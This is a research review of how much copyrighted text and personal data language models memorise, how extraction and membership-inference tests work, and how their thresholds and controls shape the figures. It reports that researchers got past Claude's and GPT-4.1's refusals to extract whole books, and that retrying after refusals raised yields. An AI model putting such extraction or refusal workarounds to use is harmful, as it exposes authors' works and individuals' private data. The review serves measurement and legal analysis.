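Cooper and colleagues ran a separate test on *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", used beam search, and kept feeding the model its own output. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in formatting, although the model also wrote "Mom" where the reference copy has "Mum". The researchers describe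 this as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

### Books in commercial models

Outsiders cannot run this test on a commercial model, because they generally have neither the weights nor the token probabilities. They have to ask the model for the text and compare its output with the original. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues did this in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the companies' paid developer interfaces, using 13 books, two of them in the public domain.

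The researchers gave the models a sentence or two from the start of each book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got past their refusals. The researchers then counted the words that matched the book in the right order, ignoring any matching stretch shorter than 100 words. Small differences, such as a changed punctuation mark, did not break a stretch.

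The table gives the share of each book that they recovered, in per cent. A dash means that the paper gives no result.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* (public domain) | 97.5 | 9.4 | 14.8 | – |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *Frankenstein* (public domain) | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 3.9 |
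| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

These shares are based on the word counts in the paper's appendix. For the first Harry Potter book, the main text gives slightly higher figures: 95.8 per cent for Claude, 76.8 for Gemini, 70.3 for Grok and 4.0 for GPT-4.1.

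A small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. The 4 per cent from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the researchers recovered about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok, or 1.3 per cent of the novel. The longest continuous near-copy was 9,070 words of *Harry Potter*, from Gemini. Recovering that book cost about 120 dollars with Claude, 8 dollars with Grok and 2.50 dollars with Gemini.

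The table does not rank the models by how much they have memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model and mostly report the most successful run. Changing two of Gemini's settings, which discourage repetition, greatly changed how much of a book they could extract. GPT-4.1's figures are low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals.

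A low figure is also weak evidence that a model has not memorised a book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but extraction recovered almost none of the book from the commercial models. Their developers may have trained them differently, or the procedure may have failed to extract text they had memorised.

As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained. None of the models could continue its opening.

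### What changes the extraction rate

**Repetition in the training data.** In the 2025 book study, the seven largest models, from several companies, had all memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites quote. The study also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 reproduced only the famous quotations, such as a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Repetition also helps to explain why models memorise much more of popular books than of obscure ones.

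How much of a book a model memorises depends on the model and how its developer trained it. Llama 3.1 8B had memorised far less of Coates's book than the larger 70B version, but a larger model does not always memorise more of a particular book. Counting only text that a model would produce with at least even odds, Pythia 12B had memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Models of similar size also differ greatly. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, 6 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B. Within Meta's series, later models had generally memorised more than earlier ones of about the same size.

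Longer prompts extracted more of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, with coverage rising from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. The gains eventually level off, and they do not appear for text the model was not trained on. The researchers extracted only the copyright notice from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel published after the training of Llama 3.1, whatever the prompt length. To use an 800-token prompt, an attacker must already have about 600 words of the text.

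How much text can be extracted depends partly on access to the model. Someone with the weights can choose how the model picks tokens, and extracting a near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* from Llama depended on that control. Chatbots tend to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it, so the standard discoverable extraction test usually fails even when the model has memorised the text. Nasr and colleagues had to use another method to extract training data from ChatGPT in 2023.

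Results can differ even between two routes to the same company's models. In early trials, Ahmed and colleagues recovered the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, but could not reliably do so through the developer interface. An authority that tested only one route could get the wrong impression.

### How the threshold changes the figure

The percentage of a book that a model is said to have memorised depends on the thresholds chosen for how probable the text must be and how long a match must be.

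The Harry Potter figures show the effect of the first choice. For the same book and model, coverage is 96 per cent if a passage needs at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being extracted, and 43 per cent if it needs at least a one-in-two chance. Lowering the threshold further finds more memorised text, but much of it is text the model will never generate in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues derived thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ from newer books by the same authors. By this measure, the model had memorised 53 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

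The same study put *The Da Vinci Code* at 68.5 per cent memorised but only 12.3 per cent realistically extractable word for word. The extractable share rises to 18.7 per cent if up to five tokens in each 50-token passage may differ. All three figures are sound, but the first suits a claim that the weights contain the book, while the other two suit a claim that users can extract it.

The length of the ending the model must reproduce matters because short matches can be coincidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2 32B, whose developer publishes its training data. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from later entries, which the model should not have been able to memorise. With a 10-token ending, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the newer ones exactly. With a 50-token ending, the rates were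 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent. An experimenter who tested only 10-token endings on training data would report about ten times as much extraction as one who used 50-token endings, and about a quarter of it would be coincidence.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a copyrighted book after additional training on other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure and says that prospective plaintiffs had been asking about using *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in lawsuits.

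The figure counts every run of at least five words in the book that matched any of the model's attempts to reproduce it. For each excerpt, the experimenters gave the model a detailed summary about half as long as the excerpt and collected 100 attempts. Cooper argues that a capable model could produce many short matches without having memorised anything, because the summaries could contain the book's names, events and sometimes its phrases. The experimenters removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from words scattered through the summary.

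Cooper also points to the paper's own results. In 24 of its 243 tests, reported coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no single output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its target excerpt. In a comparison that used invented stories for the additional training, GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, but the paper described extraction in that setting as near zero. In the main experiment, the same score would have counted as memorising almost a fifth of the book.

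Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, the longest about 460 words, are real extraction, so the criticism leaves open how much the models had memorised. The paper did not run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, a test that would show how much of the 85 to 90 per cent comes from coincidence and the summaries.

Cooper also co-wrote all the other measurements of books described above, so the results do not come from independent teams. Cooper worked for Microsoft, a defendant in the New York Times case, until December 2025. But the argument for longer matches rests on experiments that anyone with an open model can repeat.

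### Personal data

There is much less evidence on extracting personal data than on extracting books. Researchers can get a reference copy of a book and test thousands of passages from it, but a private person may appear in only a few scattered lines of the training data, and outsiders do not usually know which ones.

Staufer (2025, *What Should LLMs Forget?*) tried to measure what models have learned about individuals, as a step towards handling requests for erasure under the GDPR. Staufer took 200 people from Wikidata, the public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. The test covered each person's occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship.

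The method compares probabilities without asking the model to write anything. To test for someone's place of birth, Staufer took a sentence such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris" and replaced the true value with each of 100 alternatives from other people's entries. A score measured how much more probable each version became when the sentence named this person instead of an unspecified one. It also subtracted the effect of similar-looking names, so that a French-sounding name alone would not raise the score for a French birthplace. If the true value ranked first, Staufer counted the fact as memorised. Staufer repeated the test with eleven phrasings.

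For Llama 3.1 8B, the average memorisation rate was 38.8 per cent for the well-known people and 22.4 per cent for the lesser-known people. The latter was the highest rate for the lesser-known group among the models with published figures, and the smallest model had the lowest, at 4.4 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised at least one fact about 95 of the 100 lesser-known people. Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, had memorised nothing about 46 of them.

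These rates also depend on the counting rule. Staufer's main figures use a strict rule, although the paper describes it both as the share of phrasings that succeed and as a requirement that all eleven succeed. If one successful phrasing is enough, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B rises above 80 per cent. Staufer suggests that this lenient rule may be closer to the GDPR's test, which makes sense because an attacker can try several phrasings.

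These percentages are not extraction rates, because a true value can rank first out of about a hundred and still be too improbable for the model to output. Staufer also did not test people who were certainly absent from the training data, so it is unclear how often the method would wrongly report memorised facts about such people. The adjustment for similar names only partly solves this, since a model may guess someone's language or citizenship from a name. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a conclusion that could be drawn from general knowledge does not count as information about that person. The five facts are also public and fairly ordinary, and everyone in the study is notable enough for a Wikidata entry.

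Other studies come closer to the details that worry regulators, but each has limits. According to Staufer, ProPILE, a 2023 project, tested whether a model could supply a person's missing email address, phone number, postal address, relative or employer when given their other details. It covered one model with 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than those in current chatbots. In another 2023 study, Staab and colleagues found that large models could infer traits such as location and income from Reddit posts with up to 85 per cent accuracy. This is a privacy problem, but the information comes from posts in the prompt and does not have to be in the weights. Carlini and colleagues did extract personal contact details from GPT-2, but their method does not estimate how likely any given person's details were to come out.

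The 50-token convention for books does not work well for personal data, because a phone number is far too short to qualify. Researchers require long matches because they are unlikely to be coincidences, but some short matches are also unlikely to occur by chance. A model that picked ten random digits would have a one in ten billion chance of matching a particular phone number, so producing the correct number after someone's name can be strong evidence of memorization. Producing the correct nationality is weak evidence, because there are few plausible answers and the name may suggest the right one.

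The results for books therefore may not apply to private individuals. Famous novels are among the most repeated texts on the internet, unlike a letter that Mia Müller once wrote to a local newspaper. Müller is best placed to test whether a model contains the letter, because she can use its first sentence as the prompt. A stranger who knows only her name could not do that, and none of these studies measures how often a stranger would manage to extract the letter.

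## Does a matching output prove that the text is in the weights?

Suppose a tester types in the first sentence of Mia Müller's letter and the model returns the rest. The obvious explanation is that the model memorised the letter, but it could also have produced the words by chance, or the letter could be so conventional that any good model would finish it the same way. The prompt may have revealed the ending, or the chatbot may have found the letter on the newspaper's website. A tester can check each of these alternatives with a control, a second experiment in which memorisation is impossible. If the control also produces matches, the first match is weak evidence of memorisation.

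### Chance

The Hamburg commissioner suggested that a match may be a coincidence. For long passages of ordinary prose, arithmetic rules this out.

Researchers measure the predictability of text in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and each further bit halves the chance of guessing correctly. A rough figure for ordinary prose that a good model has never seen is 2.5 bits per token, which means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 18 per cent on average. Fifty tokens then amount to 125 bits, and the chance of producing them all in one attempt is:

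2^−125, or about 1 in 4 × 10³⁷

If a computer had made a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang, its chance of having succeeded by now would be about one in a hundred billion.

Some passages are much more predictable than average, so the most predictable passage matters too. Cooper and colleagues ran their book test on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel that Llama 3.1 cannot have seen. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion, or about one bit per token. That is about ten trillion times lower than their one-in-a-thousand threshold for counting a passage as extracted.

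The same calculation gives very different results for short strings:

| Tokens the model must produce | Total bits | Chance in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 1 in 4 × 10³⁷ |
| 25 | 62.5 | 1 in 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 25 | 1 in 34 million |
| 5 | 12.5 | 1 in 5,800 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 in 32 |

A tester who makes a hundred attempts at each of a million ten-token endings should expect about three matches by chance. The number is far higher with real text because some endings are almost completely predictable, as the OLMo 2 experiment with Wikipedia showed.

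Names and dates are even shorter. An adult's date of birth is one of about 29,000 days, which is about 15 bits of information, and knowing the person's first name or occupation can narrow the range.

A long refrain can contain few bits. If a chorus repeats a ten-token line four times, the first line contains about 25 bits and the other thirty tokens add almost nothing, because the model only has to continue the repetition. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises a Munich court for apparently relying on fragments such as a 25-word chorus when it treated a model as a copy of song lyrics. The word count alone doesn't show whether that criticism is right. Twenty-five words without repetition are about 33 tokens, or about 80 bits, which is too many to match by luck. If the same 25 words are mostly one repeated line, the total could be under 30 bits.

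### Text that any good model would write

A model can also produce a long text it has never seen if it can work the text out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model for 2 to the power of 100. The answer has 31 digits, and a model that can do the calculation will output all of them whether or not the question was in its training data.

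They solve this by comparing the tested model with a reference model that represents what a model can learn from text in general. The memorised information is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the text with the reference model minus the number needed with the tested model. If Müller's letter takes 125 bits with the reference model and 5 with the tested one, the tested model has about 120 bits of information about the letter that general knowledge does not explain. For a standard closing formula, the figures might be 8 and 5, a difference of only 3 bits.

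A good reference model is as capable as the tested one but was trained without the text. For the largest models, no such model may exist. The practical alternative is to run the same test on similar text written after training ended. For Müller's letter, that means later complaints by other readers about their landlords. If the model also completes several of those word for word, its success with her letter is weak evidence that the weights contain it.

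Morris and colleagues made this comparison with small models that they trained on deduplicated web text. They prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of 64-token training passages and checked whether they produced the rest. Models trained on very little data completed every passage. As the amount of data grew, the success rate fell until it was almost exactly the same as for 10,000 passages from outside the training data. The remaining matches were therefore the result of generalisation.

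This is good evidence that an average completion rate can include text that the model did not memorise. It applies less well to popular books, which appear many times in real training data. Generalisation cannot explain why Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the first Harry Potter novel but could not continue novels published later.

### Answers from the prompt or the web

A prompt can contain the text it is supposed to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* after them, and it did. It did equally well with a parody they had just written. ChatGPT had probably memorised the real monologue, but repeating it from the prompt was not evidence of that.

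The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the New York Times lawsuit with an extreme version of this point. He wrote that you could read the day's lead article off a toothpick if you had sufficiently exact instructions for measuring it and converting the result into letters. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that those instructions would contain the article. Any text can be "found" in a toothpick this way, but most texts cannot be extracted from a model with any prompt.

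A tester should therefore count only words that were not in the prompt, and should try the same kind of prompt on text the model cannot have memorised. Results are harder to judge when the prompt hints at the answer, as the detailed summaries in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* do. By contrast, when researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever, it eventually produced a near-exact copy of an online biography of the novelist Holly Black, which could not have come from the prompt.

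Web search can also supply the text. A tester can check that a commercial chatbot's search is off by asking for an article that the same newspaper published last week. If the chatbot reproduces that article, some form of search is still running. The control text has to be as easy to find online as the original. Ahmed and colleagues' check with a newly published novel was a good test for guessing, but it is less informative about search because the full text of a new novel is not usually on the open web.

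### Correct guesses about people

Most personal details are short, so all of these explanations are more plausible for them than for a page of a novel. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how much of the reported leakage of contact details comes from clues in the prompt. They covered 32 languages, using three multilingual models with public training data and up to 13 billion parameters.

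In one experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the largest model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in the training data. It produced 527 of the addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 of the phone numbers (0.23 per cent). They also measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. For the email addresses the model got right, the average overlap was 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for those it missed. For phone numbers, the figures were 85 and 18 per cent. Many of the prompts behind the correct phone numbers included a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero.

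The models did even worse when given only a person's name and asked for the email address. About 80 per cent of the addresses they got right were at large public providers, mainly Gmail, and the part before the @ was nearly always a version of the name. The models could also guess such addresses for people outside the training data.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated the privacy risk. Their results show that a correct address is poor evidence of memorisation when it follows a common pattern. The model may still have memorised such an address, because a detail can be both memorised and easy to guess. The models they tested are also small by current standards, and their experiments did not include attacks that use the weights.

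A model can also infer things about a person from what they wrote, as in the study of Reddit posts. If a tester pastes in Müller's letter and asks where she lives, the model may work out the city from her spelling or her rent. As a control, the tester can submit the same letter under an invented name, such as Lena Vogt. If the model gives the same answer, it got the answer from the letter in the prompt.

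Finally, a model can invent a detail that turns out to be true. If it makes up a birthday for each of 1,000 people, it will get the day and month right for about three of them. Each of those three could produce a screenshot of a chatbot stating their correct birthday. A tester can check for this by also counting the wrong answers and comparing each answer with the birthdays of other people in the group. If the answers fit the wrong people as often as the right ones, the model is guessing.

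An invented phone number can also match a real one by chance. Ten random digits are very unlikely to match one particular person's number, but much more likely to match somebody's. If a tenth of the numbers in some range are in use, about a tenth of the invented numbers in that range will belong to a real person. When Luo and colleagues asked the largest model to list phone numbers, 2,074 of its answers (0.28 per cent) were real. Such a number is evidence of memorisation only if the model also connects it with the right person.

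### Near-copies in the training data

The explanations so far would all mean that the text is not in the weights. The text may instead be in the weights because the model was trained on a near-copy or quotation of the original.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting text from the training data and training the models again. They used models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. The experiment had four steps:

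1. They trained a model on all the data.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, used 25 as the prompt and checked whether the model produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages.
3. They deleted every exact copy of those passages, which removed only about 0.05 per cent of the data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained and repeated the test.

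The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling a random sample of these completed passages and found a close variant every time. One website, for example, had a page for each of many surnames, with the same questions about the family's origins and coat of arms. A model trained on hundreds of these pages can complete the one for "McSweeney" even if that page was not in its training data.

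Liu and colleagues then applied a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. This removed about 31 per cent of the data, and the new model completed only about 1 per cent of the passages. The passages it still completed were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage by itself.

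The experiment therefore means that a word-for-word completion does not prove that the exact passage was in the training data. It still supports the weaker inference described earlier, that the data contained the wording in some form. In Müller's case, the source could be another reader's blog post that quotes her letter at length. Similarly, a publisher suing over a novel has to consider reviews, study guides and fan sites. These sources are a less convincing explanation when the model can reproduce continuous text from every chapter, because few documents other than a copy of the novel contain all of it. But somebody else could have posted that copy online.

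The 40 per cent figure should not be applied to books, because the completions were only 25 tokens long, half the usual length, and many of the passages were templates. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a repeat of the first filtering experiment with a model of about one billion parameters. Software licences and other boilerplate were prominent among the passages that model could complete.

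The results also weaken a defence that a developer might use, that it searched its training data and found no exact copy of a text. A model can learn a text without one. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by giving models additional training on altered versions of three recent texts, including part of a New York Times article. In one method, they replaced about half of the tokens in each version with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then complete the text it was tested on word for word. A developer that did this would have used the original text to make the altered versions, but a search for an exact copy would not find it.

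Deleting someone's letter from the training data and retraining the model may not stop the model from producing the letter if other people have quoted it.

### Is memorised text a copy or a set of probabilities?

Once the other explanations for a match are excluded, the remaining dispute is over how to describe the text's presence in the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a text is a copy of it under copyright law.

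If a model produces a long passage that was not in the prompt, they argue, the passage must be encoded in its parameters, because "there is nowhere else it could be". They add that the form of the encoding is irrelevant. People can't read a book by looking at a model's weights, just as they can't see a photograph by reading the numbers in a JPEG file. In 1908, the US Supreme Court held that perforated player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, partly because they were not made for people to read. Congress extended copyright law to piano rolls the following year, and the current Copyright Act covers works that people can perceive only with the aid of a machine.

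They also think a model can contain a memorised text even if it produces that text only some of the time. They compare such a model to a jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time but still contains it. But they accept that the probability has to be high enough to exclude coincidence, since a monkey at a typewriter has some chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities*.

#### The comparison with MP3 and JPEG

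MP3 and JPEG are lossy formats, which make files smaller by discarding information, mainly details that people are unlikely to notice. An MP3 of a song is still a copy of the song, even though the original data cannot be recovered exactly from it. Likewise, a model may contain a text even if it is much smaller than its training data or reproduces the text with small errors.

The JPEG comparison is less accurate for the model as a whole. JPEG compression keeps a recognisable version of every picture, whereas training leaves a few texts almost intact and no recoverable trace of most others. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the text on the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann add that some parts are blurrier than others. Nolte and colleagues compare training to a ZIP file, which is misleading because a ZIP file preserves everything that went into it.

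Another difference, which Haviv and colleagues raised about PDFs, is that opening a file is far more reliable than extracting text from a model. A model also has no index of what it has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann acknowledge such differences but consider them legally irrelevant. This part of their argument is about US law, and a court could reasonably give the differences more weight, especially if the user must already have much of the text to extract the rest.

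#### The reply that weights hold only probabilities

Anthropic, defending a lawsuit by music publishers, told the court that its model's parameters represent statistical correlations and that the model does not store its training texts. Wyczik similarly writes that language models store statistical relationships, not verbatim copies.

It is correct to say that a model learns patterns, but this also describes memorised text. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a "pattern" can be as specific as the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of a particular Douglas Adams novel, and a model that has learned enough such patterns has learned the novel.

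A 50-token passage carries about 125 bits of uncertainty for a model that has never seen it. If training raises the probability of each correct token to 99 per cent, less than one bit remains. The probabilities then determine the passage almost completely, so for text like this there is no practical difference between storing the probabilities and storing the passage.

If training raises the probability of each token only to 50 per cent, 50 bits remain. The weights supply about 75 of the 125 bits, but a user would need around a quadrillion attempts to get the passage. The two sides' legal tests give different answers in this case. Cooper and Grimmelmann count a text as memorised if anyone could reconstruct it by any means, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Wyczik would recognise a copy only if people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. Extraction experiments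 cannot show which legal test is right.

### What a model's capacity rules out

Wyczik also argues that models are too small to contain the works they were trained on. The argument relies on the estimate by Morris and colleagues that a language model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues got this figure by training small models on random strings. Random strings have no general patterns to learn, so a model must have memorised anything it can predict about them. Each string had 64 tokens chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model had only 100 bits of uncertainty left about a string, it had stored 604. They added up the stored bits over all the strings and kept enlarging the dataset until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits.

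The figure is an estimate for one family of models. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Both experiments used models far smaller than those in commercial chatbots. Morris and colleagues also note that their figure is a lower bound, because training does not necessarily find the most efficient way to store the data.

Even so, the estimate rules out the claim that a model contains all its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 0.05 per cent of that text. Higher estimates of how much models memorise, such as the 0.1 to 10 per cent cited by Nolte and colleagues, come from different models. They can also count repeated text more than once, although a model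 needs to store it only once.

For a model with one billion parameters, the estimate gives a capacity of about 450 megabytes. That is far less than the training data but still enough for many entire books, so it does not support Wyczik's suggestion that models cannot store entire works word for word. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so 450 megabytes would hold more than 1,600 books of that length as plain text, or more than 20,000 at 2.5 bits per token and about four characters per token. Even at the lower estimate of 0.8 bits per parameter, the model could hold several hundred as plain text.

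A working model also needs capacity for grammar, facts and everything else it has learned, so it will hold far fewer books than this. But capacity limits only the total, not how a model divides it between texts, and the book experiments show that the division is very uneven.

The capacity limit is even less of an obstacle for personal data. A ten-digit phone number has about 33 bits, which is the capacity of roughly nine parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter.

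## Can membership inference prove that a text was used in training?

Even if nobody can extract Mia Müller's letter from a model, she may want to show that the developer trained on it. Membership inference looks suited to this because it needs only a measurable trace of the letter in the model's behaviour. Researchers mostly report how well such tests work on average. An accuser also needs to know how often the test gives a positive result for a text the developer never used, and that rate is very hard to get for commercial models.

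### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A membership inference test gives each text a score and labels the text a "member" of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token. For ordinary prose outside the training data, the loss is about 2.5 bits per token. Training reduces the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that a text is a member.

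Researchers describe a test by its true positive rate, the share of members it reports as members, and its false positive rate, the share of non-members it reports as members. If a test flags 38 of 1,000 letters from the training data and 10 of 1,000 other letters, its true positive rate is 3.8 per cent and its false positive rate is 1 per cent. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. A test that flags the same share of both groups is no better than chance.

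Many papers summarise a test by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that averages like this hide whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can establish anything about an individual.

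The same problem appeared in a real experiment. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and held out another 25,000 as non-members. A test based on loss was right about 60 per cent of the time. But of the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss, which the test rated most likely to be members, only 48 per cent were members. The 1 per cent with the highest loss were all non-members. The test could therefore provide good evidence that a picture was not in the training data, but it was useless for showing that one was. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent, for this reason.

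### The likelihood-ratio attack

Loss is a poor score mainly because some texts are more predictable than others. A standard rental clause has a low loss whether or not the model saw it in training, while an eccentric letter can have a high loss even if the model did see it. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the model's behaviour on a record with the behaviour to expect in each case. Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, works as follows:

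1. The tester draws many random training sets from the same kind of data as the target model's, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. The tester trains a model on each set. These reference models should resemble the target model as closely as possible. Most of the experiments used 256 of them.
3. The tester measures how confident each reference model is on the record and rescales the values so that they roughly follow a bell curve. This gives one curve for the models trained with the record and another for the models trained without it.
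4. The tester measures the target model's confidence on the record, on the same scale.
5. The tester divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.

The result is the likelihood ratio:

Λ = *p*(observed value | trained with the record) / *p*(observed value | trained without the record)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained without Müller's letter average a loss of 2.6 bits per token on it, and models trained with it average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. If the target model's loss is 2.1, the ratio is e³, so that loss is about 20 times as probable if the letter was in the training data as if it was not. For the rental clause, both groups might average 0.9. A loss of 0.9 then gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, even though the loss is far lower than on the letter.

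By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can find more members than one that uses the exact likelihood ratio at the same false positive rate. LiRA only estimates this ratio, because it reduces each model to one number and assumes those numbers follow bell curves. An "offline" version needs less computation because it trains only models without the record, then checks how unusual the target model's confidence would be among them. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, its true positive rate was at most 20 per cent lower than that of the full attack.

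At that false positive rate, LiRA found 8.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 members, and the loss test found almost none. Average accuracy obscures this difference, at 63.8 per cent for LiRA and 59.4 per cent for the loss test. LiRA did worse on text, finding 1.4 per cent of the members for a small language model trained on about half a million sentences for twenty passes.

These figures may also be too favourable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA loses much of its advantage when developers take ordinary precautions against overfitting. When members were rare among the records tested, a much larger share of the positive results was wrong. At the strictest thresholds, LiRA also flagged different records from one run to the next. The paper still describes LiRA as useful for ranking records by risk, which developers are more likely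 to need than accusers.

### Why outsiders cannot measure the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no membership inference attack, present or future, can give convincing evidence that a commercial model's developer used a particular text. They start from what proof requires. An accuser has to show that the test result would be unlikely if the developer had not trained on the text. For a text *x* and training data *D*, the relevant rate is:

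false positive rate = Pr[the test reports *x* | the model was trained on *D* without *x*]

This rate is a probability over models, because training involves chance and can produce many different models from the same data. Zhang and colleagues make the condition precise by imagining a developer who collects *x* with the rest of the data, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it. Measuring the rate would require retraining the model many times without *x*.

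Outsiders cannot retrain a model like ChatGPT this way because they do not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and retraining would be far too expensive even if they did. Academic researchers avoid these problems by training small models on data they have chosen themselves, but the error rates they measure apply to those models and texts and may not hold for a different model with secret training data.

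Accusers can still get a suggestive result by testing a commercial model, but they lack a sound estimate of how often the test would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues exempt from this criticism random canaries planted before publication, watermarks, and long passages extracted from the model, which limit the error in other ways.

Outsiders cannot retrain the model, so they usually run the test on texts that the model certainly did not see and count how many it flags. This measures how often the test wrongly flags different texts for one model, rather than how often it would wrongly flag one text across many models trained without it. Suppose that half of all the models a developer could have trained without Müller's letter would, by chance, predict the letter unusually well. The test then has a false positive rate of 50 per cent for her letter. If the same models predict every other letter poorly,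 a tester who checks those other letters will estimate a rate of zero.

This problem goes away if the owner picks the text at random from a set of equally suitable alternatives before publishing it. The tester can then compare the published text with the alternatives. People don't write letters, articles and novels this way, so researchers have looked for texts to use in place of the missing alternatives.

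### Comparing a text with newer ones

The easiest texts to rule out are those written after training ended. In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues used this to build WikiMIA, an early and influential benchmark. Its members are passages from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are from pages created after the start of 2023. They also proposed a score called Min-K%, which averages only the least probable tokens in a text so that predictable words do not dominate the result. A refined version later achieved the best published result on WikiMIA, a true positive rate of 43.2 per cent at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

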